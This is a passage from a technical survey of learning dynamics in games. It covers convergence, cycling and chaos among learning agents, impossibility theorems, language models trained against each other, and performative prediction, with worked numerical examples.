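for any two different states w and v. If v is an equilibrium at which all the gradients are zero, the inequality becomes g(w) · (w − v) > 0, so moving against the gradients always brings the agents closer to v. Agents that follow their gradients continuously therefore converge to it from everywhere, and there can't be a second equilibrium. For steps of fixed size, the standard result needs a stronger condition, that the left side be at least some positive multiple of the squared distance between w and v. Gidel and colleagues call this strong monotonicity and report that plain gradient steps then converge at an exponential rate. The xy game with costs meets the condition, as does Cournot's market for any number of firms. The xy game without costs doesn't, because the left side of the inequality is always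 exactly zero.

*Two-player zero-sum games*, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, generally require a different learning rule or a weaker goal. If each agent assigns probabilities to a finite set of actions, optimistic or extragradient steps bring the agents' current strategies to equilibrium. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends this result to a wider class of problems, called coherent, and shows that the distance to a solution shrinks at every step in these problems.

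Being zero-sum guarantees very little about whether a game converges. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which one agent's loss is x² + y² and the other's is the negative of that. The first agent settles at x = 0, while the second pushes y to infinity. With three or more agents, being zero-sum is no real restriction, because adding a dummy player whose loss is minus the sum of everyone else's makes any game zero-sum.

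### What no-regret learning guarantees

The weaker goal is for the agents' average play to converge while their current play keeps moving. In the xy game with alternating steps, the averages of x and y over time shrink towards zero even though the agents never get there. (With simultaneous steps the averages diverge along with everything else.)

Much of the theory of average play depends on *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose the copying agent in the heads-and-tails game gains a point for each match and loses one for each mismatch. If the other agent played heads in 60 of 100 rounds, "always heads" would have earned 20 points. If the copying agent earned 5, its regret is 15, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero or below, whatever the others do.

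Learners in one large family, Follow the Regularized Leader, add up what each action would have earned so far, then play the mix of actions whose total is highest after subtracting a penalty for relying on too few of them. A well-known member is *multiplicative weights*, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, in continuous time, the average regret of these learners falls in proportion to 1/t.

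If every agent is a no-regret learner, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. The four-round cycle of the heads-and-tails pair meets this condition because each agent averages zero points and would also average zero with either fixed action. In two-player zero-sum games, the agents' individual action frequencies also form a Nash equilibrium.

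Elsewhere the concept is weak. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose rock–paper–scissors gives one point for a win, minus one for a loss, and minus three to both players for a tie. Each move also has a second version that works the same way but scores 0.1 points less. If the players use only these worse versions and play the six combinations that don't tie equally often, each averages −0.1. A player that switched permanently to ordinary rock, paper or scissors would tie a third of the time and average −1, so neither player has any regret. Yet in every round, each could have gained 0.1 by using the ordinary version of the same move.

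### Why current strategies keep returning

Mertikopoulos and colleagues asked whether the learners' current strategies also settle. They studied two-player zero-sum games, such as heads-and-tails, that have an equilibrium giving every action a positive probability. They proved that the strategies in these games are *recurrent*, meaning that from almost every starting point, they return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often.

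For multiplicative weights in heads-and-tails, this follows from a conserved quantity. If the agents choose heads with probabilities p and q, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant in continuous time. Suppose the copying agent starts at 80% heads and the other at 50%. The product is then 0.04, but at the equilibrium, where both are at 50%, it would be 0.0625, so the agents can never reach the equilibrium. Instead, both probabilities swing between 20% and 80% forever, averaging 50%.

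The general proof uses a conserved quantity of this kind, which keeps the agents in a bounded region, and the fact that the game's motion preserves volume. Volume is preserved because an agent's payoff from each action depends on the others' strategies and not on its own. If states are measured by the differences between the actions' total earnings, a set of starting states may change shape as the game runs, but its volume stays the same. The set therefore can't converge to a point, which would shrink its volume to zero. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a motion that preserves volume within a bounded region returns again and again close to almost every starting point.

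Recurrence also occurs when the two agents use different members of the learning family, and in networks of agents where every linked pair plays a zero-sum game. Current play does converge if the game has only one equilibrium, and in it each agent plays one action with certainty. In intermediate cases, the agents gradually stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses and continue to cycle among the rest.

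The theorem concerns continuous time, and the behaviour is worse in discrete rounds, as in the xy game. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that the whole family then moves away from such equilibria, even with shrinking steps. They also cite later work that found chaos. Regret doesn't distinguish between learners that converge, cycle or behave chaotically, because all three can have equally low regret.

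### Recent results on current play

The distinction between average and current play matters in practice because a developer who trains two neural networks usually deploys the final versions, which represent current play. Averaging a network's parameters over training doesn't generally average its behaviour.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a method for making the strategies that agents play converge when otherwise only their averages would. Each agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm privately but plays the running average of the strategies it produces. The algorithm still needs the payoff that its latest private strategy would have earned against the others' latest private strategies, which nobody has played. If payoffs are linear, the agent can calculate this by subtraction. Suppose an action earned 0.5 against the average of the others' first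 two private strategies and 0.2 against the average of their first three. It would have earned 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4 against the third. No agent has to see another's strategy, but all of them must use the method, or the subtraction gives the wrong answer.

Other work studies how fast play converges. Optimistic gradient steps converge *linearly* in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. According to *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024), an algorithm has to forget old payoffs for its current play to converge fast. Optimistic gradient steps use only the last two gradients, whereas multiplicative weights uses the sum of all past payoffs. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) proves linear rates in harmonic games,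 which game theorists treat as the counterpart of potential games.

Agents make slower progress when they learn only the payoff of the action they took, known as *bandit feedback*. For a broad class of two-player zero-sum problems, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that the error of current play falls roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the agents can also see each other's actions, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives a rate of T^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

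*A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes that such modified learning rules can be used only if someone can dictate the agents' internal algorithms. A laboratory that trains both sides can do this, but when the agents belong to different owners, nobody can require them all to learn optimistically.

### Q-learning with other learners

In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation, called a Q-value, and corrects the estimate after every attempt. A lone agent's estimates converge to the true values if it keeps trying every action in every situation and gradually makes smaller corrections. This convergence is guaranteed only if the same action in the same situation always leads to the same distribution of results. Another agent that is learning at the same time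 breaks this requirement.

Giving the program everyone's rewards and having it compute an equilibrium at each step does not repair the method in general. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, shows this with a game that has only two states. However, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) recall in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* that one such method, minimax-Q, provably converges in zero-sum games.

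In state 1, player 1 chooses whether to keep the game there or send it to state 2. In state 2, player 2 chooses whether to keep it there or send it back. Player 1 earns 1 for each round it keeps the game and 3 for each round player 2 keeps it. Player 2 earns 1 for each round it keeps the game and 3 each time player 1 sends it over. Each round of delay reduces a reward's value by a quarter. If player 2 always keeps the game, player 1 does best to send it (worth 9, against 4 for keeping it). Player 2 should then send it back, so that player 1 will send it over again (about 5.1 against 4). Sending is now worth nothing to player 1, so it should keep the game (4 against 0). Player 2 should then keep it too (4 against 0), and the cycle repeats. The only stationary equilibrium is random, with player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

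Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the Q-values don't contain enough information to find these probabilities. Another game with different rewards has the same Q-values at its equilibrium but different probabilities, so no rule that uses only Q-values can be right for both. Value iteration, the planning calculation behind Q-learning, cycles on this game. In 26% of random games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the methods tested converged. One of the methods settled into a repeating sequence of strategies about 99% of the time, and neither player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

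### Exploration can stabilise or destabilise

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover a better one, so Q-learners usually explore. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyses a version called *smooth* Q-learning. When an agent's action probabilities stop changing, each is proportional to exp(r/δ), where r is the action's expected reward and δ is the exploration rate. The agent nearly always picks the best action when δ is near zero, and picks at random when δ is very large. A state in which every agent's probabilities satisfy this formula is a *quantal response equilibrium*.

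Exploration stabilises learning in competitive games. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) prove that smooth Q-learners with any positive exploration rates converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium in networks of zero-sum games with any number of agents. The reward for exploring acts much like the cost in the modified xy game, because it depends only on the agent's own strategy and adds to the symmetric part. However, the agents settle at the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

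In coordination games, exploration can also remove the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Leonardos and Piliouras use the Stag Hunt, in which two agents earn 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 2 and the stag hunter earns nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria. When both agents explore at the same rate δ, the formula gives a stable state at δ = 0.36 in which each hunts the stag about 85% of the time, but this state disappears at about δ = 0.363. At δ = 0.37, in the only remaining stable state, each agent hunts the stag about 2% of the time.

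If the agents then reduce exploration back to zero, they keep hunting the hare and earn 1.5 each instead of 3. Leonardos and Piliouras show that enough exploration by just one agent can trigger this switch to the hare. A similar change persisted after De Marzo and colleagues added committed agents and then removed them.

The same mechanism can also leave agents better off. In another of their games, the equilibrium that survives heavy exploration also pays both agents more, so temporarily increasing exploration moves agents from the worse equilibrium to the better one. They prove that both the gain and the loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large, even in potential games, where smooth Q-learning always converges for fixed exploration rates. A developer who tunes the exploration rate is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, among equilibria.

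### Language models trained against one another

Human preferences can make a language model cycle between answers during training. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A model that always learns to switch to an answer most raters prefer to its current one moves from A to C to B and back to A. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to give the answer raters prefer. In this example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

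In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) apply the extragradient idea to this game. They add KL regularisation, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, and prove that current play converges linearly to the equilibrium of the penalised game. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise finds that this penalty stabilises learning in zero-sum games with several states. Like exploration, the penalty draws play towards an equilibrium when it would otherwise only rotate. It also shifts the equilibrium, in this case towards the reference model. The proofs cover idealised strategies, which a neural network can only approximate.

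A model's strategy can also stop changing during training without having reached equilibrium. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of outputs and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) examines the case where one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game and the training program scores each output in both roles within the same group. An output that earns 1 in one role earns −1 in the other, so the group's average is zero, the two signals for each output cancel, and the model learns nothing about the game. Its strategy holds steady, which could be mistaken for convergence. The problem disappears if the two sides are separate copies of the model or the program scores the roles in separate groups.

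Learners can also converge reliably to an outcome that is bad for all of them. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by exploiting the other, but both would do better by cooperating. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) describes 2017 work by Leibo and colleagues in which agents that learned independently converged to defection, although cooperation would have given them higher rewards. One response is LOLA, a method published in 2018 in which each agent includes the other's expected next learning step in its own gradient. But Balduzzi and colleagues caution that LOLA has no convergence guarantee and can change the game's fixed points.

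*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related method, Advantage Alignment, on pairs of Qwen-2.5-7B models that trained together. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. In a negotiation game, they cooperated with agents trained to maximise the two sides' combined reward and avoided exploitation by agents trained with ordinary multi-agent GRPO. The results were averages over eight training runs with a fairly small model, and every opponent had stopped learning before the test.

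## Chaos, and what no learning rule can guarantee

Outside the favourable classes of games, agents that learn from one another may neither settle nor repeat a cycle. Their strategies can move chaotically, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast them. Several theorems limit what any learning rule can achieve across all games, so a better rule may not solve the problem.

### The Lyapunov exponent

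In the earlier example of chaos, two agents turned each number x into 4x(1 − x), and starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 soon led to very different numbers. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast such gaps grow. Each round multiplies a tiny gap by the absolute value of the rule's slope at the current number, which here is |4 − 8x|. The exponent is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of that factor.

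Starting from 0.3, the first five factors are 1.6, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82. Their product is about 20, and the gap between the two paths grows from 0.001 to 0.019 in those five rounds. For almost every starting value, the average logarithm approaches ln 2, or about 0.69, so a tiny gap typically doubles every round. A positive exponent means sensitive dependence, while a negative one means that nearby paths come together. A system with several quantities has several exponents, and the largest determines whether small gaps grow.

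An error of one part in a thousand in the starting value ruins a forecast of this path after about 10 rounds, one in a million after 20, and one in a billion after 30. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only ten rounds. Long-run averages are much easier to forecast. For almost every start, the number averages 0.5 and is below 0.25 in a third of rounds.

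### Rock–paper–scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players who learn rock–paper–scissors from experience. Each player changes a move's frequency at a rate equal to that frequency times the amount by which the move's payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. This is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, so the players' strategies keep returning close to where they started, but the path in between may be regular or chaotic.

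The researchers varied the payoff for a tie. One player earned ε and the other lost ε, which kept the game zero-sum. At ε = 0, they found only regular motion. They tried five starts in which the first player chose rock half the time and paper between 1% and 5% of the time. At ε = 0.25, the paths from the starts with 1%, 2% and 3% paper were chaotic. At ε = 0.5, the path from the 4% start was chaotic too, and the largest exponent was about 0.062, so a small gap between paths doubles roughly every 11 units of the model's time. Regular paths lie arbitrarily close to chaotic ones in this game, so knowing the start only approximately isn't enough to predict which kind will follow.

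The players still earn the equilibrium payoff on average, although their payoffs fluctuate more than they would at equilibrium. Sato and colleagues argue that chaos helps explain why such learning could persist. If one player's strategy changed in a regular pattern, an opponent able to extrapolate could exploit it, but chaotic changes are hard to predict.

Long-run averages do not always settle. When the tie payoffs added up to less than zero, play moved from rock to paper to scissors and stayed near each move for longer and longer. The length of each stay grew in proportion to the number of stays so far, so the hundredth stay would make up only about 2% of the total time up to that point, and the averages could settle. In the standard model of a single population that learns this game, the stays grow exponentially. If each stay lasts twice as long as the one before, the latest always takes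 up about half of the total time, so the averages never settle.

### Random games with many moves

Rock–paper–scissors might be a special case. To find out what is typical, *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studied two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs. Each player had 50 moves, and the payoffs stayed fixed while the players learned.

Each player keeps a score for every move. At each update, the player reduces the old score by a fraction α and adds the payoff the move would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × score). A small α makes past payoffs count for longer, and a large β makes the probabilities more sensitive to small differences in score. If the scores stop changing, each equals the move's payoff divided by α, so the ratio α/β has the same role as the exploration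 rate δ in smooth Q-learning.

Galla and Farmer varied this ratio and the correlation between the two players' payoffs. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, summarise the outcome as three regimes:

| Memory | Payoffs | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Strongly opposed | One fixed point |
| Long | Less strongly opposed | Cycles or chaos |
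| Long | Positively correlated | Many stable fixed points |

In the chaotic regime, a move could be very likely for a while and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The strategies could also vary in many independent directions. An opponent who faces a cycle or simple chaos can predict what comes next by looking for similar episodes in the past and seeing what followed. When the strategies vary in many directions, close matches are too rare to find in any realistic amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable for this reason, whatever algorithm the players use.

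Sanders and colleagues extended the model to more players. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they calculated that learning has a single stable fixed point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The unit of payoff here is the typical difference between moves when all the opponents play at random. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. More players therefore need to forget faster, or explore more, to settle.

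For two players in a zero-sum game, any positive α is enough for convergence, which agrees with the proof by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove. With three or more players, a random zero-sum game can be chaotic even with some forgetting. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because the game doesn't break up into zero-sum games between pairs of players.

The formula marks where the single fixed point stops being stable, not where chaos begins. Sanders and colleagues report that most of the unsettled motion they examined in competitive games was chaotic, but they did not publish the exponents. Their simulations were small, with 12 moves per player in three-player games and 4 in five-player games, because the payoff tables quickly become enormous. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, so even a long simulation may not show how the system eventually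 behaves.

### How far random games resemble real tasks

Galla and Farmer propose using a real game's payoff correlation and its players' learning parameters to place it on their map of regimes, since any payoff table is a possible random draw. This argument is weak for highly structured games. In Cournot's market, for example, producing 20 units earns nearly the same as producing 21, and every firm's output affects the others through one price. Galla and Farmer's calculation describes typical random tables, which have neither property.

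The learning rule is an idealisation as well. The players update only after enough rounds to average out chance, and they know what every unused move would have earned. When Galla and Farmer compared their parameters with estimates from experiments on people, pooled data gave α/β ≈ 0.03, which could put non-zero-sum games in the chaotic regime. But those experiments offered only a few moves, and the estimates varied considerably between games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two players and two moves each, but left open whether real players learn this way. The random-game results can't give the probability of chaos in a particular market or negotiation.

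### Chaos on two roads

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) studies a congestion game in which a large population of drivers chooses every day between two roads, and the travel time on each road rises in proportion to its traffic. Unlike random games, this is a potential game, so small enough learning steps lead to equilibrium.

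If the drivers use multiplicative weights, the share x on the first road changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) / [x(t) + (1 − x(t))e^(a(x(t) − b))],

where b is the equilibrium share and a is the total traffic multiplied by the learning rate. The slope at equilibrium is 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium is stable as long as a is below 2/[b(1 − b)]. More traffic has the same effect as faster learning, because it increases the cost differences to which the drivers respond.

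If 30% of drivers use the first road at equilibrium, the stability limit is a ≈ 9.5. At a = 12, the share of drivers on that road alternates between about 6% and 54%. At a = 20, it cycles through about 3%, 87% and 0.01%.

If a rule of this kind, which turns one number continuously into another, has a cycle of three, it also has cycles of every other length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. Mathematicians call this *Li–Yorke chaos*. Bielawski and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of learning rules and any fixed learning rate, it appears whenever traffic is heavy enough, unless the two roads have equal costs. With equal costs, heavy traffic makes the drivers swing between two mirror-image splits.

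Even when the theorem applies, a typical start can lead to a regular path. At a = 20, a start with 10% on the first road still approaches the three-day cycle. In simulations with other settings, however, Bielawski and colleagues found chaotic attractors that could be reached from ordinary starts. One learning rule, with an equilibrium share of 61%, produced chaos from about a = 3.15, although the equilibrium remained stable until about 3.28. Between those values, the equilibrium would pass a Jacobian test, but a start farther away could lead to chaos.

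The average share of drivers on each road converges exactly to the equilibrium share, whether the path settles, cycles or is chaotic. But the drivers can still be much worse off than at equilibrium. In the three-day cycle above, the first road carries its equilibrium share of 30% on average, yet the average cost per driver is 78% higher. Most of the extra cost comes from the day when 87% of the drivers crowd onto the more easily congested road.

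### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

A better rule might avoid chaos in any one of these games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether a single rule could reach equilibrium in all games, and proved that none can under four conditions:

- Each agent's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and everyone's present strategies, but not on the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell call such a rule *uncoupled*.
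- The rule is deterministic and runs in continuous time, with no memory beyond the present strategies.
- The adjustment varies smoothly with the strategies, and small disturbances at equilibrium die out exponentially.
- The same rule has to work for every game in a family that includes all the games close to a certain example.

The agents need not try to raise their payoffs, so the result also covers rules that nobody would call rational. Each game in the family has only one equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose among several.

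One of their examples has three players in a circle, each choosing between two actions and wanting to differ from the next player. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose each action with probability 0.5. The proof relies on a slight change to the third player's payoffs, which moves the first player's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the other two at 0.5. A convergent rule must keep the first player's probability fixed at this new equilibrium. But the first player's rule doesn't depend on the third player's payoffs, so it must also keep that probability fixed at 0.51 in the original game when the others' are 0.5.

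The first player therefore has no tendency to correct its own deviation, and its diagonal entry in the Jacobian is zero. The same is true of the other two players. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here the eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability in continuous time requires all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that agents who experiment at random can still find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if one exists, by remembering only the last two rounds. For example, an agent can repeat its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. The agents stop changing their actions once they happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row. With two actions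 per agent and one such equilibrium, this takes on the order of a million rounds for ten agents and about a trillion for twenty. Other random rules reach approximate equilibria in games without an equilibrium of this kind.

Other learning rules can be slow too. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that the communication needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents, if each initially knows only its own payoffs. For a *correlated equilibrium*, it grows only polynomially. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying. Uncoupled agents can learn to play one without such a signal, because their shared history coordinates them. No-regret learners reach the still weaker coarse correlated equilibria.

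The theorem also does not cover two-player zero-sum games or potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that knowing a game belongs to such a class reveals information about the other agents' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for instance, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

### Equilibria that form a ring

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* considers learning rules that are deterministic, memoryless and continuous, and allows agents full knowledge of one another's payoffs. Even with that knowledge, there is a game in which no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run outcomes.

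The game is a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose equilibria form a closed ring of six line segments. The players' strategies fill a four-dimensional space without holes, and they can't all flow to the ring if the ring as a whole is to attract them. This is for a reason similar to why the points of a solid disc can't all flow to its rim if nearby points must move in nearly the same way. The points around the centre would have to part in different directions, which would tear the disc, so some point must stay behind.

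The theorem still allows the players to reach *some* equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* points out that a rule can pick one equilibrium and move every strategy straight towards it, so the players reach it from any starting point. But this rule moves players away from the other equilibria on the ring.

The ring also depends on exact coincidences between payoffs, which almost any small change removes. Games without such coincidences always have convergent rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* partly answers this objection with approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. For a range of games near the original one, no rule has the set of approximate equilibria as its long-run outcome, even when the permitted gain is as large as about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. This result again concerns the set as a whole,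 since a path to an exact equilibrium also ends at an approximate one.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium has the more practical flaw that somebody must find the equilibrium first. Even for two players, finding one is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a general method for these problems whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which here is the size of the game.

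*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* shows that computing a single step of this rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. The step points along a line that contains the equilibrium, and the paper gives a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. If the step could be computed quickly, the equilibrium could be too.

The paper conjectures that every rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium has steps that are hard to compute, unless all PPAD problems are easy. The known hardness of finding equilibria does not prove this, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, the paper does prove that no rule with easy steps can have an easily computed quantity that tracks progress by falling at every step until the players reach equilibrium.

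These theorems don't determine how a particular deployed system will behave. Two companies' pricing agents face only one market, and simple learning may converge there even if it doesn't converge in every game. Language models usually sample their outputs and often read a record of earlier rounds, so the results for deterministic, memoryless rules don't apply to them directly. The hardness results concern the worst case as games grow, and a small game can be easy to solve. Failing to reach an equilibrium isn't necessarily bad, since both players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma do better if they both cooperate than they do at its only Nash equilibrium.

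### Predicting a set of states instead

If equilibria don't describe where play goes, one can instead predict the set of states among which it keeps moving. In the 1970s, the mathematician Charles Conley called a state *chain recurrent* if the system can return to it by following its own rule with occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges have to be. Fixed points, cycles and the states of a chaotic attractor are all chain recurrent. Conley proved that every continuous deterministic system on a bounded space that includes its boundary eventually approaches its set of chain-recurrent states. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* treats this set as the natural description of long-run play.

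Unlike a list of Nash equilibria, this prediction requires knowing the learning rule as well as the payoffs. It also narrows the possibilities more in some games than in others. In the Stag Hunt under continuous-time multiplicative weights, the chain-recurrent states are just the fixed points, and almost every start leads either to both agents hunting the stag or to both hunting hares. In heads-and-tails under the same rule, each start follows its own closed loop, but small nudges can carry the agents from one loop to the next, so every state is chain recurrent and the prediction rules nothing out. The conserved quantity used in the recurrence proof is more informative there, because it identifies the loop each start will follow.

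## Retraining on data that other systems have changed

The learners in the last two sections respond directly to one another's strategies. AI systems can also influence one another indirectly, through their training data. When a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take it, and the resulting traffic enters the next training set of every app that covers that road.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining, so they study when repeated retraining converges and whether the resulting model is good.

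### When retraining settles

Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that people or markets produce while the model is in use. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data produced while it is in use, so that retraining returns the same model.

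Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from every start if

ε < γ/β.

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the lowest rate at which the slope of the loss rises as the parameters move past their best value. If γ is large, the loss is a steep-sided bowl, and a small push barely moves its lowest point.
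- The *smoothness* β is the highest rate at which that slope can change when the data or the parameters change.

If the deployed parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges.

If the forecast is a single number and the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1. Retraining then converges if the target moves by less than the forecast does. For example, if the target is 50 plus half the forecast, a forecast that starts at 60 becomes 80, then 90, then 95, and approaches 100.

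The limit can't be relaxed in general, because for any ε at or above γ/β there are problems in which retraining never settles. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1, and no stable forecast exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the outcome are common in practice, because decision-makers often act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold.

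The theorem also doesn't cover most neural networks, since their loss is rarely convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without convexity under slightly different assumptions about how the data change with the model.

### Why a stable model need not be the best one

The best model to deploy is the one with the lowest loss on the data that it will produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this model *performatively optimal*. Retraining isn't designed to find it, because each round fits a model to the latest data without accounting for how that model will change them.

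A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, because publishing it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance of heads to only 76.7%, but it has a lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds to it. The choice between the stable and the optimal forecast therefore depends on whether accurate probabilities or a low average error matters more.

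In other cases the stable model is bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the worst model available when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Suppose a seller chooses an advertising effort between 0 and 1. An effort of e costs e²/2 and brings in revenue of e times the public's interest, which settles at 0.75 times the effort. If the seller treats the latest level of interest as fixed, the best effort equals that level, so each retraining cuts the effort by a quarter. The effort converges to zero, where the seller makes no profit. Any positive effort would be profitable once interest had settled, and an effort of 1 would make 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

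Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between stable and optimal parameters is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This bound is useful when the data respond weakly to the model. For the seller, it is 1.5, which is more than the whole range of possible efforts.

### Two forecasters

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extends the theory to several models whose data depend on all of them. Its examples include ride-hailing companies that forecast demand to set prices, while passengers compare prices across apps, and navigation apps. A set of models is stable if each is the best fit to the data they produce together. When each model's loss depends only on its own parameters and data, companies can retrain without coordinating, because each fits only its own latest data.

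With εᵢ as the sensitivity of model i's data to a change in all the models' parameters together, Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable set if

√[Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²] < 1.

Because the sum runs over all the models, a group can fail the condition even if every member would pass it alone.

Suppose forecasters A and B each predict one number. A's target is 0.5 times A's forecast plus 0.6 times B's forecast minus 10, and B's target follows the same rule with the roles swapped. If B's forecast stays at 100, A's target is 50 plus half of A's forecast, as in the earlier example, so A settles at 100. Likewise, B settles at 100 if A's forecast stays at 100.

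Now suppose both retrain every round, with A starting at 102 and B at 100. Their forecasts are 101 and 101.2 after one round, 101.22 and 101.20 after two, and 101.33 and 101.33 after three. The gap between them is multiplied by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 each round, so it quickly becomes negligible. But their common error grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 each round, and both forecasts are near 103 after ten rounds, 111 after 25 and 217 after 50. These two factors are the eigenvalues in the spectral-radius test, and the forecasts diverge because one of them is greater than 1 in absolute value.

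Neither company would find much wrong with its own model, because each forecast is the best fit to the latest data and misses the next outcome by only a tenth of its own distance from 100. Someone who changed A's forecast while keeping B's fixed would measure a sensitivity of 0.5 and conclude that retraining is safe.

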